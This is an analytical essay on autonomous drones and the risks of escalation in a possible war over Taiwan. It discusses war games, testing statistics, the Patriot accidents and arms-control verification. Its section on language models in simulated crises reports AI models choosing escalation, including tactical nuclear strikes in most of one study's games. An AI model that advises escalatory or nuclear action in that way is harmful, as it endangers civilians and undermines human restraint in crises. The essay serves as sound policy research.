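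The *Aquatic Tiger* war game lasted two days and gave the American team imagined long-range undersea drones. Such drones need autonomy to operate because underwater communication is too poor for commanders to redirect them easily. The game explored how the United States might use the drones, but it can't show that they would work, because they were imagined.

The most detailed recent plan is *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), which adapts Paparo's idea for Taiwan's own forces. It is a concept with calculations, not a war game, and the autonomy it requires depends on the distance from shore:

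- Between 80 and 40 kilometres out, long-range drones, drone boats and underwater drones would attack any ship they found, because Taiwan could not count on having the communications to pick out particular ones.
- Between 40 and 5 kilometres, mines would slow the landing craft while salvos of 15 to 20 drones hit them from several directions.
- In the last 5 kilometres and on the beach, soldiers would use FPV drones with final guidance or a wire, together with rockets and missiles.

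The outermost weapons would probably count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, though the directive doesn't bind Taiwan. They could be fairly simple. An underwater drone could let a set number of ships pass before attacking, as some mines do, or listen for a particular engine noise.

Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles could damage about 10 ships, and that the drones alone would hit two or three. They assume the drones are fairly unreliable, so better software might improve this result, but the missiles would do most of the damage. The Chinese navy has more than 140 large warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids.

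### Quantity, range and autonomy

These studies tend to treat more drones, longer-range drones and smarter drones as one advantage. A simple multiplication separates them:

expected hits = drones available × share that can reach the enemy × hit rate

If 10% of 10,000 drones can reach the enemy and 15% of those hit, the result is 150 hits. Raising the hit rate to 75% gives 750, but so does buying 50,000 drones instead of 10,000, or giving half of the original 10,000 enough range. The calculation leaves out interceptors, which make extra drones more valuable when the defender has few interceptors left.

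Final guidance is by far the cheapest of these improvements, at $100 or less for a small drone. Once a military has it, the hit rate can rise by at most a third, from 75% to 100%, and further gains have to come from more drones and longer range. Taiwan could make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year when Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote, and it wants to make 180,000 by 2028. Reaching that target would probably help Taiwan more than a second generation of targeting software.

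Ukraine's long-range campaign also shows that numbers and range can make drones effective. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did severe harm to Russia even though air defences could shoot them down. Some of these drones navigate without satellite signals, but a person often still steers the final approach.

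Fuller autonomy would also let each soldier launch more drones, a benefit the multiplication leaves out. A force can launch only as many drones as it has crews for, and Taiwan's military is chronically short of people. If one soldier could launch 20 drones that found enemy ships on their own, Taiwan could use a large stockpile in the few hours when it mattered. This is probably the best military argument for weapons that choose their own targets.

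### How long a lead would last

Ukraine has usually introduced new ideas in drone warfare, and Russia has usually copied them. An earlier CNAS report gives FPV attack drones as an example. The Institute for the Study of War reported that by early 2025 Russia was systematically using drones against Ukrainian supply routes along the entire front. Bondar found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software.

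China has copied American drones in peacetime too. Pettyjohn said it had made cheaper versions of large types such as the MQ-9 Reaper, according to *The Pentagon Is Planning a Drone ‘Hellscape’ to Defend Taiwan* (Keller, 2024). It may also learn from other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share military knowledge and that AI methods tested in battle are spreading. Selling a drone abroad can spread its technology further, because both buyers and enemies who capture one can take it apart.

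A rival can also make a lead less useful without matching it. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that better jamming, false navigation signals and other defences have made autonomous systems less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024.

If the PLA responded to an American advance as quickly as it has to new methods in Ukraine, the United States might have a lead of one to two years, though this is a guess based on little evidence. Keeping the advance secret would make the lead last longer, but the advance would then get its first real test in the war itself.

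Bondar and Mande expect a much longer advantage for the country that first builds software to coordinate thousands of drones. They compare it to the first atomic bomb, which they say gave its owner a strategic advantage for a generation. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did, and Russia is already building an answer to Delta, the Ukrainian system that Bondar and Mande present as a model. Their history of Delta supports their view better than the bomb comparison does. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and soldiers have been asking for improvements ever since, so a rival that stole the program would still lack that experience.

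### Inventing a weapon and learning to use it

Michael Horowitz, who ran the survey experiments described earlier, argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that how much a country gains from a military innovation depends less on inventing it first than on being able to afford it and reorganise to use it. Britain used the first tanks in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the French had, partly because it grouped its tanks together and gave them radios.

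A NATO exercise in 2025 suggests that drones follow the same pattern. Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and "effectively" neutralised two NATO battalions in a day, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. NATO countries can buy the same sort of drones, but the Ukrainians had years of practice.

If Horowitz is right, a Chinese lead in research would be less alarming than a lead in training troops to use the technology, and the PLA's habit of waiting for orders could waste much of its new software. The American services have an organizational problem too, since each is building its own system for coordinating drones. Under his theory, an American pause in some kinds of research might do little harm, while a rule that kept autonomous drones out of exercises could deprive units of years of practice. The Pentagon's directive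 avoids most of that loss because it lets units train with such drones before the final approval.

### Why a lag could be costly

A war over Taiwan might be too short for the slower side to catch up. Russia had years to copy Ukraine's drones, but Paparo is planning for a month, and a landing could succeed or fail within days. An advantage that normally disappears in a year would outlast such a war. China could also choose to attack while it was ahead.

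A lead in autonomy could be a large advantage if jamming were heavy enough, because drones that depend on a radio link might then achieve almost nothing. Controlling drones by fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but only works at short range. The Belfer Center expects better defences against semi-autonomous drones to make fully autonomous ones more urgent.

The most damaging Chinese advance would probably be software that could search for hidden weapons on land. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan relies on Taiwanese teams surviving the first bombardment and hiding in cities and forests, with rockets or drones in ordinary-looking pickup trucks. If thousands of Chinese drones could find those trucks without a link to a pilot, the defence might collapse before the fleet arrived.

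A lag in autonomy could also weaken deterrence. If Chinese leaders expected their drones to keep working under jamming while Taiwan's failed, they might think an invasion would be quick and launch one, even if they were wrong about the software. But they would also weigh missiles, submarines and the economic cost, so a lead in drone autonomy would be decisive only if they were already close to attacking.

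### Why coming second might cost little

China would need better target-recognition software than Taiwan and the United States, because it would be looking for small vehicles among thousands of similar ones, while they would mostly be looking for ships on open water. The defenders could be years behind in recognising targets on land and still have drones good enough to attack an invasion fleet. China would try to confuse these drones with decoys and militia boats, but a drone that hit the wrong vessel in the fleet would still add to the disorder.

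Drones are also only part of the defence. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that they increasingly help advanced weapons reach the target rather than replacing them. In his RUSI article *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, he points out that Ukraine leads the world in developing and using military drones but was still slowly losing ground. Ukraine might have lost far more without them, but several years of being ahead did not make up for having fewer soldiers than Russia.

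The third premise of the falling-behind argument is therefore much stronger for basic autonomy than for a lead in advanced autonomy. A military whose drones can't operate under jamming is at a serious disadvantage, but the remedy is cheap and mostly leaves the choice of target to a person. Beyond that, missile stocks, range and factories probably matter more than further gains in autonomy, unless one side learns to find hidden launchers on land.

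China may also not invade at all. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy and thinks American leaders, fearing escalation, would then restrict autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines. Ships would stop and inspect each other for weeks, so a drone that attacked any vessel it found would be of little use to either side.

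## Accidents, testing and unintended escalation

During a blockade, when two fleets face each other but haven't started shooting, a drone that hits the wrong ship could start a war rather than add to the damage of one already under way. The last premise of the falling-behind argument is that loosening the limits on autonomy is less dangerous than lagging. Whether that is true depends on how often weapons rushed into service fail and what their failures lead to.

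### Software that learns from examples

Programmers train a drone's camera software to identify missile launchers by giving it thousands of labelled pictures rather than a written description. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, and it can end up relying on features that no person would use. If most of the launchers in the pictures stood among trees, for instance, it might treat trees as a sign of a launcher.

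Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the result brittleness, a sharp drop in performance in conditions the training data didn't cover. Their example is software trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testing in too few places can make the problem worse. If engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but keep adjusting it until it passes trials in Europe, it may get worse in places where nobody has tested it, such as the tropics or East Asia. A drone tuned for Ukraine's open fields could perform poorly on Taiwan's wooded hills, and its makers might not find out beforehand.

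Rare failures are hard to find even when the test conditions are right. If a weapon makes a dangerous mistake with probability p on each use, the chance that it completes n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/p trials, so testers need that many without a mistake to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes 300 trials, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. Nobody will fly a $100,000 drone that often, and although simulations can run that many trials, they only cover conditions that someone thought to include.

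Tired human pilots watching grainy, delayed video also hit the wrong targets, and there is little public data for comparing their error rate with the software's.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The best-documented accidents with weapons that can fire automatically happened during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies whatever its radar detects. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks in March and April 2003, killing three airmen.

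On 23 March 2003, the software of a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought the missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were much too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer told the crew to ready the launchers but not to fire, but the battery launched because it was in automatic mode.

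The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it. The panel also pointed out that there had been many chances for a mistake, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully each time. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the formula above, testers would have needed about 60,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that low.

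The Patriot accidents show how little a supervisor can do with a minute to decide and almost no information except what the same software provides. They are not evidence about modern image recognition, because Patriot's software followed written rules and didn't learn from pictures. The current directive would probably exempt an automatic Patriot battery from senior review if it were defending a base while its crew watched.

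### Drone boats off California

Accidents with newer American systems have been less deadly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California the month before, a software fault had stalled one drone boat and another had run into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea, though he survived. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, and the Pentagon suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with a company that supplied some of the control software.

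That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software had rejected their instructions and stopped during an earlier Navy exercise. Stopping is a sensible response in an empty test area, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane or under fire becomes an obstacle or a target, so engineers can't give it one response that is safe in every situation. Because trials are meant to find faults like these, the accidents were a reason to delay fielding the boats but not to stop developing them.

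The much deadlier strike on the Iranian school in Minab in February 2026 doesn't belong in this record, because the weapon was not autonomous. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article from later that year, American forces used an AI targeting system in planning the bombing campaign, but it was unclear whether the system had any part in choosing the school, and officials had published no cause. An autonomous weapon would still depend on the same kind of information about where civilians are.

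### Testing swarms with fewer testers

Swarms multiply the number of situations that testers have to consider. Suppose each of 20 drones is searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact. The swarm can then be in 5²⁰ combinations of these states, or about 95 trillion. Most are similar and testers can sample them, but the sample may miss a dangerous one. Drones can also spread mistakes when they share information. If one drone labels a fishing boat as a landing craft and shares the label, the other 19 may treat the boat as a confirmed target.

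A realistic test also needs an enemy swarm, and neither country will let the other test against its drones. American testers have to guess how Chinese software would react, and a new version may make their guess useless a month later.

Tests also need independent review, and cuts in May 2025 reduced the Pentagon's operational testing office from about 174 people, including contractors, to 46. Hegseth said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts may not reduce the number of tests, but they leave fewer people to challenge a service that badly wants its new weapon to pass. In a race, the Pentagon could give up safety for speed this way without announcing it. Nobody has publicly traced an accident to the cuts, but it is too soon for most of their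 effects to have appeared.

### Decisions too fast for leaders to stop

NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act, such as a drone boat misfiring. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that provokes a stronger response than expected, as when the other side mistakes a patrol of drone boats for the start of an invasion. Autonomy could lead to both in several ways.

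Speed is one way that autonomous weapons can cause unintended escalation. Suppose a commander expects an attack by hundreds of drones and sets the base's defences to fire without approval. Some Chinese surveillance drones come too close, and the defences shoot them down, along with a crewed aircraft behind them that nobody decided to fire at. Nobody has disobeyed an order, and the president hears about it afterwards.

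Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS (2021) warned that people might then lose control over escalation and find the war much harder to end.

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban missile crisis with modern weapons. Kennedy could have programmed his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that ran the blockade and then told Moscow so. That might have deterred the Soviets, much as a driver can win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But Kennedy could not then have made exceptions. In the real crisis, he let a Soviet tanker through while he waited for Moscow's answer.

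Horowitz doubted that militaries would easily give up this control, writing that "few things are more important" to them in a crisis than awareness and control over decisions (quoted in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). Fast weapons also don't speed up every part of a crisis. Ships take days to cross an ocean, and a weapon's reaction time matters only after someone has authorized it to fire without further approval. Human control has its own dangers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

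### Two systems that react to each other

In "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability" (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer described how unintended escalation could happen automatically. In their scenario, two swarms of autonomous weapons monitor each other at close range during a crisis. Whichever fires first could destroy much of the other, so both sides program theirs to respond within seconds. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch and fires. The other fires back, and each attack triggers the next. The two militaries could not have tested this exchange beforehand, because each keeps its software secret.

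The exchange grows or dies out depending on how strongly each side replies, as in Richardson's equations. If each system answers every shot with 1.5 shots, one mistaken shot leads to about 58 shots in the tenth reply, which comes after 20 seconds if each reply takes two seconds. If each system answers with 0.8 shots on average, the exchange dies out. A military that programmed its drones to return less fire than they received would be at some disadvantage in a real battle, but much safer if an exchange started by mistake.

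Writers on the subject often compare a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict by reacting to each other, with the "flash crash" of May 2010. Trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones index fell almost 9% within minutes before recovering. A five-second automatic halt in one futures market helped to stop the fall, but no exchange could impose a halt on two hostile militaries. Drones do run out of ammunition, which could limit the escalation. The flash war also remains a theory, as there appears to be no public case of two autonomous forces fighting each other.

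### Signals that the other side misreads

In a naval crisis, a captain can warn another ship by following it closely or firing across its bow, and can show restraint by turning away. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm things down. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

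People can also misread a drone's actions. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had ordered it. Even if Washington truthfully blamed a software malfunction, Beijing would have good reason not to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim to avoid blame.

### The pressure to strike first

Weapons can also make waiting seem dangerous. Suppose a war does a government 60 units of harm if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy does, and peace does none. If q is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the expected harm from waiting is 100q, so striking first looks better once q passes 60%. If drones make surprise attacks more effective and cut the harm from striking first to 40, the threshold falls to 40%. Each side knows the other can make the same calculation, which raises its own estimate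 of q.

Altmann and Sauer expected swarms to increase the pressure to strike first, but some drones could reduce it. Thousands of drones in trucks and sheds along a coast are a less tempting target for a surprise attack than a few big ships and airfields, because the attacker would miss most of them. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan would have this advantage. The pressure is worst when drones are good at surprise attacks and easy to destroy before launch, as they would be if massed in a harbour within the enemy's reach.

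### Conventional drones and nuclear forces

A drone that hunts missile launchers could cause a nuclear crisis even if it worked as designed. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a drone's camera couldn't tell which one was on board. An American commander might send the drones to stop conventional attacks on air bases, and they might destroy part of China's nuclear force. Chinese leaders wouldn't know whether that was the aim.

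Governments might react even before a war. Experts gathered by RAND worried that faster analysis and better sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Countries might respond by automating the nuclear weapons themselves. RAND (2020) gives the example of Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean and strike the American coast after an attack on Moscow. Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) reported that experts were most troubled by how hard it was becoming to separate nuclear from conventional targeting decisions.

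James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment said in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that if the United States used AI so much better than China that it might quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. This complicates the falling-behind argument, because the pressure grows with the American lead. But Acton's point would apply to any weapon that won the war quickly, so it isn't a reason to restrict autonomy in particular.

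China is also adding warheads and silos, which makes its nuclear force as a whole harder to threaten. Nobody has publicly shown that drones can reliably find hidden launchers. That ability would probably be the most dangerous advance in military autonomy, as well as one of the most useful.

### War games with autonomous weapons

RAND looked for these effects in an exploratory war game that it reported in 2020. Players commanded both crewed and autonomous systems and chose how much autonomy to allow. They changed the settings to signal resolve and commitment, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crews with machines might not be seen as a weaker commitment to an ally. The game shows that autonomous systems could speed up a crisis, but it can't show how likely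 this is, because it was a single game with no matching version in which people controlled everything.

The Hoover Institution at Stanford runs a more detailed game about a crisis over Taiwan. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a session in autumn 2025, in which the writer played one of China's top military leaders. The Chinese navy had a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of all its ships in the region. The system had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group chose a setting that required a human order before the system fired, and kept it as the crisis got worse. The system still malfunctioned, killed Americans and brought the United States and China close to war.

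The organisers wrote the malfunction into the script, so the game is not evidence of how likely one is. The players' caution is more informative, because they had heard assurances that the system was reliable. They were right to be cautious about a figure of 95%. If the system misclassifies 5% of harmless contacts and 5% of attackers, and two of the 200 contacts it sees in a day are attackers, then on average it will catch 1.9 attackers and raise 9.9 false alarms. About five in six alarms will therefore be false.

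In randomised crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, changing how advanced the rival's AI was had no observable effect on the players' strategy, according to *Algorithmic Stability*. This counts against the idea that fear of a rival's AI will make leaders reckless, but it doesn't show how they would respond if a machine fired by mistake.

### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, thinks drones can calm a crisis because losing a machine creates less anger and less need to retaliate than losing a person.

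To test this, *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed plane, and all four people on board died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

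None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Seven teams is a small sample, but if three teams were going to choose strikes whatever the aircraft, the probability that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

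In 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone, President Trump behaved much like the teams. He said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) gives two further reasons why drones may calm a crisis. Drones can collect intelligence that helps avoid a conflict, and a drone attack may offend the target's honour less.

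The main objection is that states will risk more incidents when their losses matter less, which Lin-Greenberg himself calls a "moral hazard". The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force. Opponents also shoot more readily at drones than at crewed aircraft. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonia in September 2025, they intercepted them without shooting them down. If a crewed incident had a 4% chance of leading to war and a drone incident had a 1% chance, drones would reduce the danger only if they caused fewer than four times as many incidents.

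A bigger problem is that Lin-Greenberg's games did not test autonomous weapons. The drone was unarmed, a person flew it, and it was the target of the attack. An autonomous weapon could kill someone by mistake. If an American drone boat sank a Chinese coastguard ship, China would lose a crew, and his results suggest that its government would want to retaliate. His evidence therefore supports replacing crewed patrols with drones, but not letting the drones decide when to fire.

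### Defences that deter

Autonomous weapons might also deter war by making an attack look hopeless. Chinese leaders might expect to destroy Taiwan's headquarters and jam its radios in the first hours of an invasion. If they also expected thousands of drones to keep sinking landing craft without orders, they would have less reason to invade. Taiwan would also have less reason to strike first, because its drones would still be useful after a Chinese attack. The argument is most convincing for short-range drones that can't reach the Chinese mainland, since these mainly threaten an invading force.

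Autonomous drones can deter Beijing only if it believes they work, and it can't inspect their software. A public record of successful tests would help persuade it, so deterrence is a poor argument for testing less.

The calming effect of drone losses also weakens deterrence. An attacker who kills American sailors can expect the United States to fight, while one who destroys an uncrewed patrol may expect a protest and perhaps a cyberattack. That may be why RAND found that crewed forces could deter better. If a navy replaced too many of its crews with drones, incidents might be less likely to escalate, but its opponent might be more willing to attack.

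### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also let AI models play the leaders in simulated crises. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Peaceful actions were more common, however, and nuclear attacks were rare. AI companies have long since replaced those models.

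Later models did no better in a study that Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other. At least one tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield, went off in 95% of the games, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). But Payne writes in his account for the college that a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear attacks on civilians only once.

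The result may depend heavily on the game's design. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe games they ran as analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their AI players settled a border dispute without war, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, while Payne's picked from a list. They admit they don't know which difference mattered.

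These studies are only indirectly relevant to drones, because software that recognises a landing craft doesn't decide whether to go to war. They are more relevant to the advice officers get from AI models. The commander of US forces in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. Escalatory advice from a model might persuade an officer to let a swarm fire without approval, but the officer would still have to give that order.

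### The cost of waiting and the cost of a fault

Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk depends on how soon a war is likely and how much time testing adds. If, for illustration, the chance of a war over Taiwan is 4% a year and proper testing takes an extra six months, there is about a 2% chance that war starts during the delay. That chance could be higher if Beijing was waiting for such a gap and knew about this one.

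A fault that testers miss stays in the weapon until someone finds it. Suppose the Navy sends armed autonomous drones on 1,000 patrols a year near Chinese ships, and they wrongly attack once in 20,000 patrols, close to the Patriot missile system's rate per flight in 2003. The chance of at least one wrongful attack would then be about 5% a year. Most such attacks might not start a war, but the United States probably would not lose a war for lack of a single weapon either.

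The comparison therefore depends on the weapon. Final guidance for a short-range drone gives an enemy no pretext in peacetime, because the drone stays in storage until a war begins. Hurrying that guidance is a reasonable risk. So is hurrying interceptors that shoot only at other drones, as long as crewed aircraft stay clear of them. The last premise is weakest for an armed drone that patrols among Chinese ships and picks its own targets, because it has many chances to start a war by mistake.

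The Navy could require a person to approve each attack by such drones, drop that rule once a war started, and train its crews to operate with and without it. But the players in RAND's game changed their autonomy settings during the crisis to show resolve, and a real commander might be tempted to do the same before the fighting started.

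## Whether limits on both sides could be checked

If the US Navy required a person to approve every attack by its patrol drones, a Chinese captain watching one couldn't tell, because a drone boat that waits for its operator's approval looks and moves like one that doesn't. Even if both governments wanted to limit their drones this way, each would need a way to check whether the other was doing so.

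### The same machine with different software

Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to check than the missile limits that inspectors verified during the Cold War. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can distinguish permitted targeting software from banned software in this way. An inspector can see a drone's camera and processor, but not what the program does with the picture.

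Reading the program wouldn't prove compliance either. Inspectors could confirm that all 1,000 drones in a depot wait for an operator, but technicians could load a different version that night. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider this the main weakness of inspections, since updating software is far quicker than building missiles. Inspections would also expose secrets, because anyone who learned how a drone recognises a ship would know how to fool it. Engineers may eventually find ways to monitor software continuously, or to prove that it obeys a rule without revealing the rest of it. Until then, Scharre and Lamberth expect inspections to remain a weak check.

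But before loading the software, a military must train it, fly it against realistic targets and teach crews to trust it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argued that activity on this scale would be hard to hide. That is less reassuring now that both countries openly test swarms and automated guidance. Satellite images might show 50 drones hitting 50 old trucks in a desert, but they wouldn't show whether a person or the software had chosen the trucks.

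The ease of switching also limits how much a country can gain by cheating. If both countries have tested drones that could pick their own targets, and the only barrier to using them that way is a rule requiring human approval, the country that discovers cheating can change its own software within days. Long delays in detecting cheating, which ruin cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matter less when the other side can catch up this quickly. The cheating country would still have the advantage of surprise, which could be serious in a short war over Taiwan.

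### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that a drone had no autonomous mode. They proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, turns the last part of the recording into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different hash. The box stores the hash with the time of the order.
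3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires.
4. International inspectors collect the hashes from time to time. The recordings stay with the military, and the hashes alone reveal nothing about the attacks.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that a drone acted alone, the inspectors ask for the recording. They check that it matches the hash and that the order came before the shot.

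This would catch a military that let its drones choose targets and invented the orders later. It would also help an honest government answer a false accusation without publishing its tactics.

The scheme would miss any drone without a glass box, so a country could keep an unregistered stock. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the recording later, but the recording could have been staged, with software choosing the target while someone sat at the controls. An operator who approved a target every three seconds on the software's advice would also leave perfect records. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring commanders to judge targets without relying on machine recognition, but a recording can't show how carefully a commander considered a target.

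Random checks would catch more violations than checks made only on suspicion. If 5% of recorded attacks lacked a valid order, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however many attacks there had been. But two countries at war would be very unlikely to let inspectors in, so sealed records would be most useful for peacetime incidents.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann argue that these records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating not worth the risk, because its military benefits were "uncertain and hypothetical". The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence of some of those benefits. Their 2013 paper was more cautious, considering such measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets but saying that weapons of strategic concern might need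 stronger measures. A fleet of drones built to sink warships off Taiwan would surely be of strategic concern.

### Limits on size and number

Another approach is to limit what outsiders can see, such as a drone's size, range or warhead, rather than its software. Several Cold War treaties did this by restricting whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five countries, with American, British and Japanese tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3. It did not provide for inspections, perhaps because countries expected to see such large ships under construction. The naval limits lasted 14 years, until Japan let them expire.

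The United States, Britain and France then agreed on new limits, with an "escalator clause" that would raise them if Japan refused to sign. A drone agreement could include a similar clause, loosening the limits if China stayed out or built too many drones. This would partly answer the argument that restrictions would make the United States fall behind.

Washington and Beijing might cap the number of armed uncrewed ships above 100 tonnes, or of stealth attack drones the size of the GJ-11. Satellites would have a fair chance of detecting a large excess, but they would miss aircraft kept in hangars and anything small enough to store in a truck. Limiting advanced chips wouldn't solve this problem, since a drone can recognise targets with a small module sold for civilian robots.

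Scharre and Lamberth suggest that countries worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, because nobody could verify a ban on only the autonomous ones. Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to verify. To be easy to verify, though, both bans would have to cover many useful weapons that nobody objected to. Having seen drones used in Ukraine, neither the Pentagon nor the PLA is likely to accept that.

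### Bans on attacking people and rules on use

A narrower ban would let drones select ships, aircraft and vehicles as targets, but not people. Gubrud and Altmann would go further, allowing autonomous fire only in close defence against incoming missiles and shells. Governments have discussed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, though SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that they still disagree about which belong in each group.

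A ban on autonomous drones selecting people as targets would restrict the United States and China little at sea, where most targets are ships and aircraft, but more in a battle for Taipei. Over a long war, investigators could probably detect widespread cheating from captured drones and from attacks on soldiers in places where no radio link could work. A single violation would be very hard to prove, because a remote pilot could have made the same attack, as pilots in Ukraine already do when they hunt individual soldiers. Either side could easily add the ability to select people in secret, because free image-recognition programs can label them. The ban would also still allow a drone to destroy a truck full of soldiers.

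Rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use have a poor record in war. Treaties signed between the world wars required submarines to warn merchant ships before attacking and to provide for the safety of the ships' crews. But a submarine that surfaced to give warning was easy to ram or shoot, and Britain armed its merchant ships. Even an unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position. Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, but within weeks Germany was making exceptions. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after Pearl Harbor.

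The rules failed because following them took away much of what made a submarine useful. Requiring a person to approve each attack would also make a drone much less useful once it lost its radio link, since it would have to break the rule or turn back. Such a rule probably wouldn't survive the first days of a war over Taiwan, whoever had signed it. It would be much easier to follow in peacetime, when nobody is jamming the link and the drone can wait for approval.

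### Germ weapons and blinding lasers

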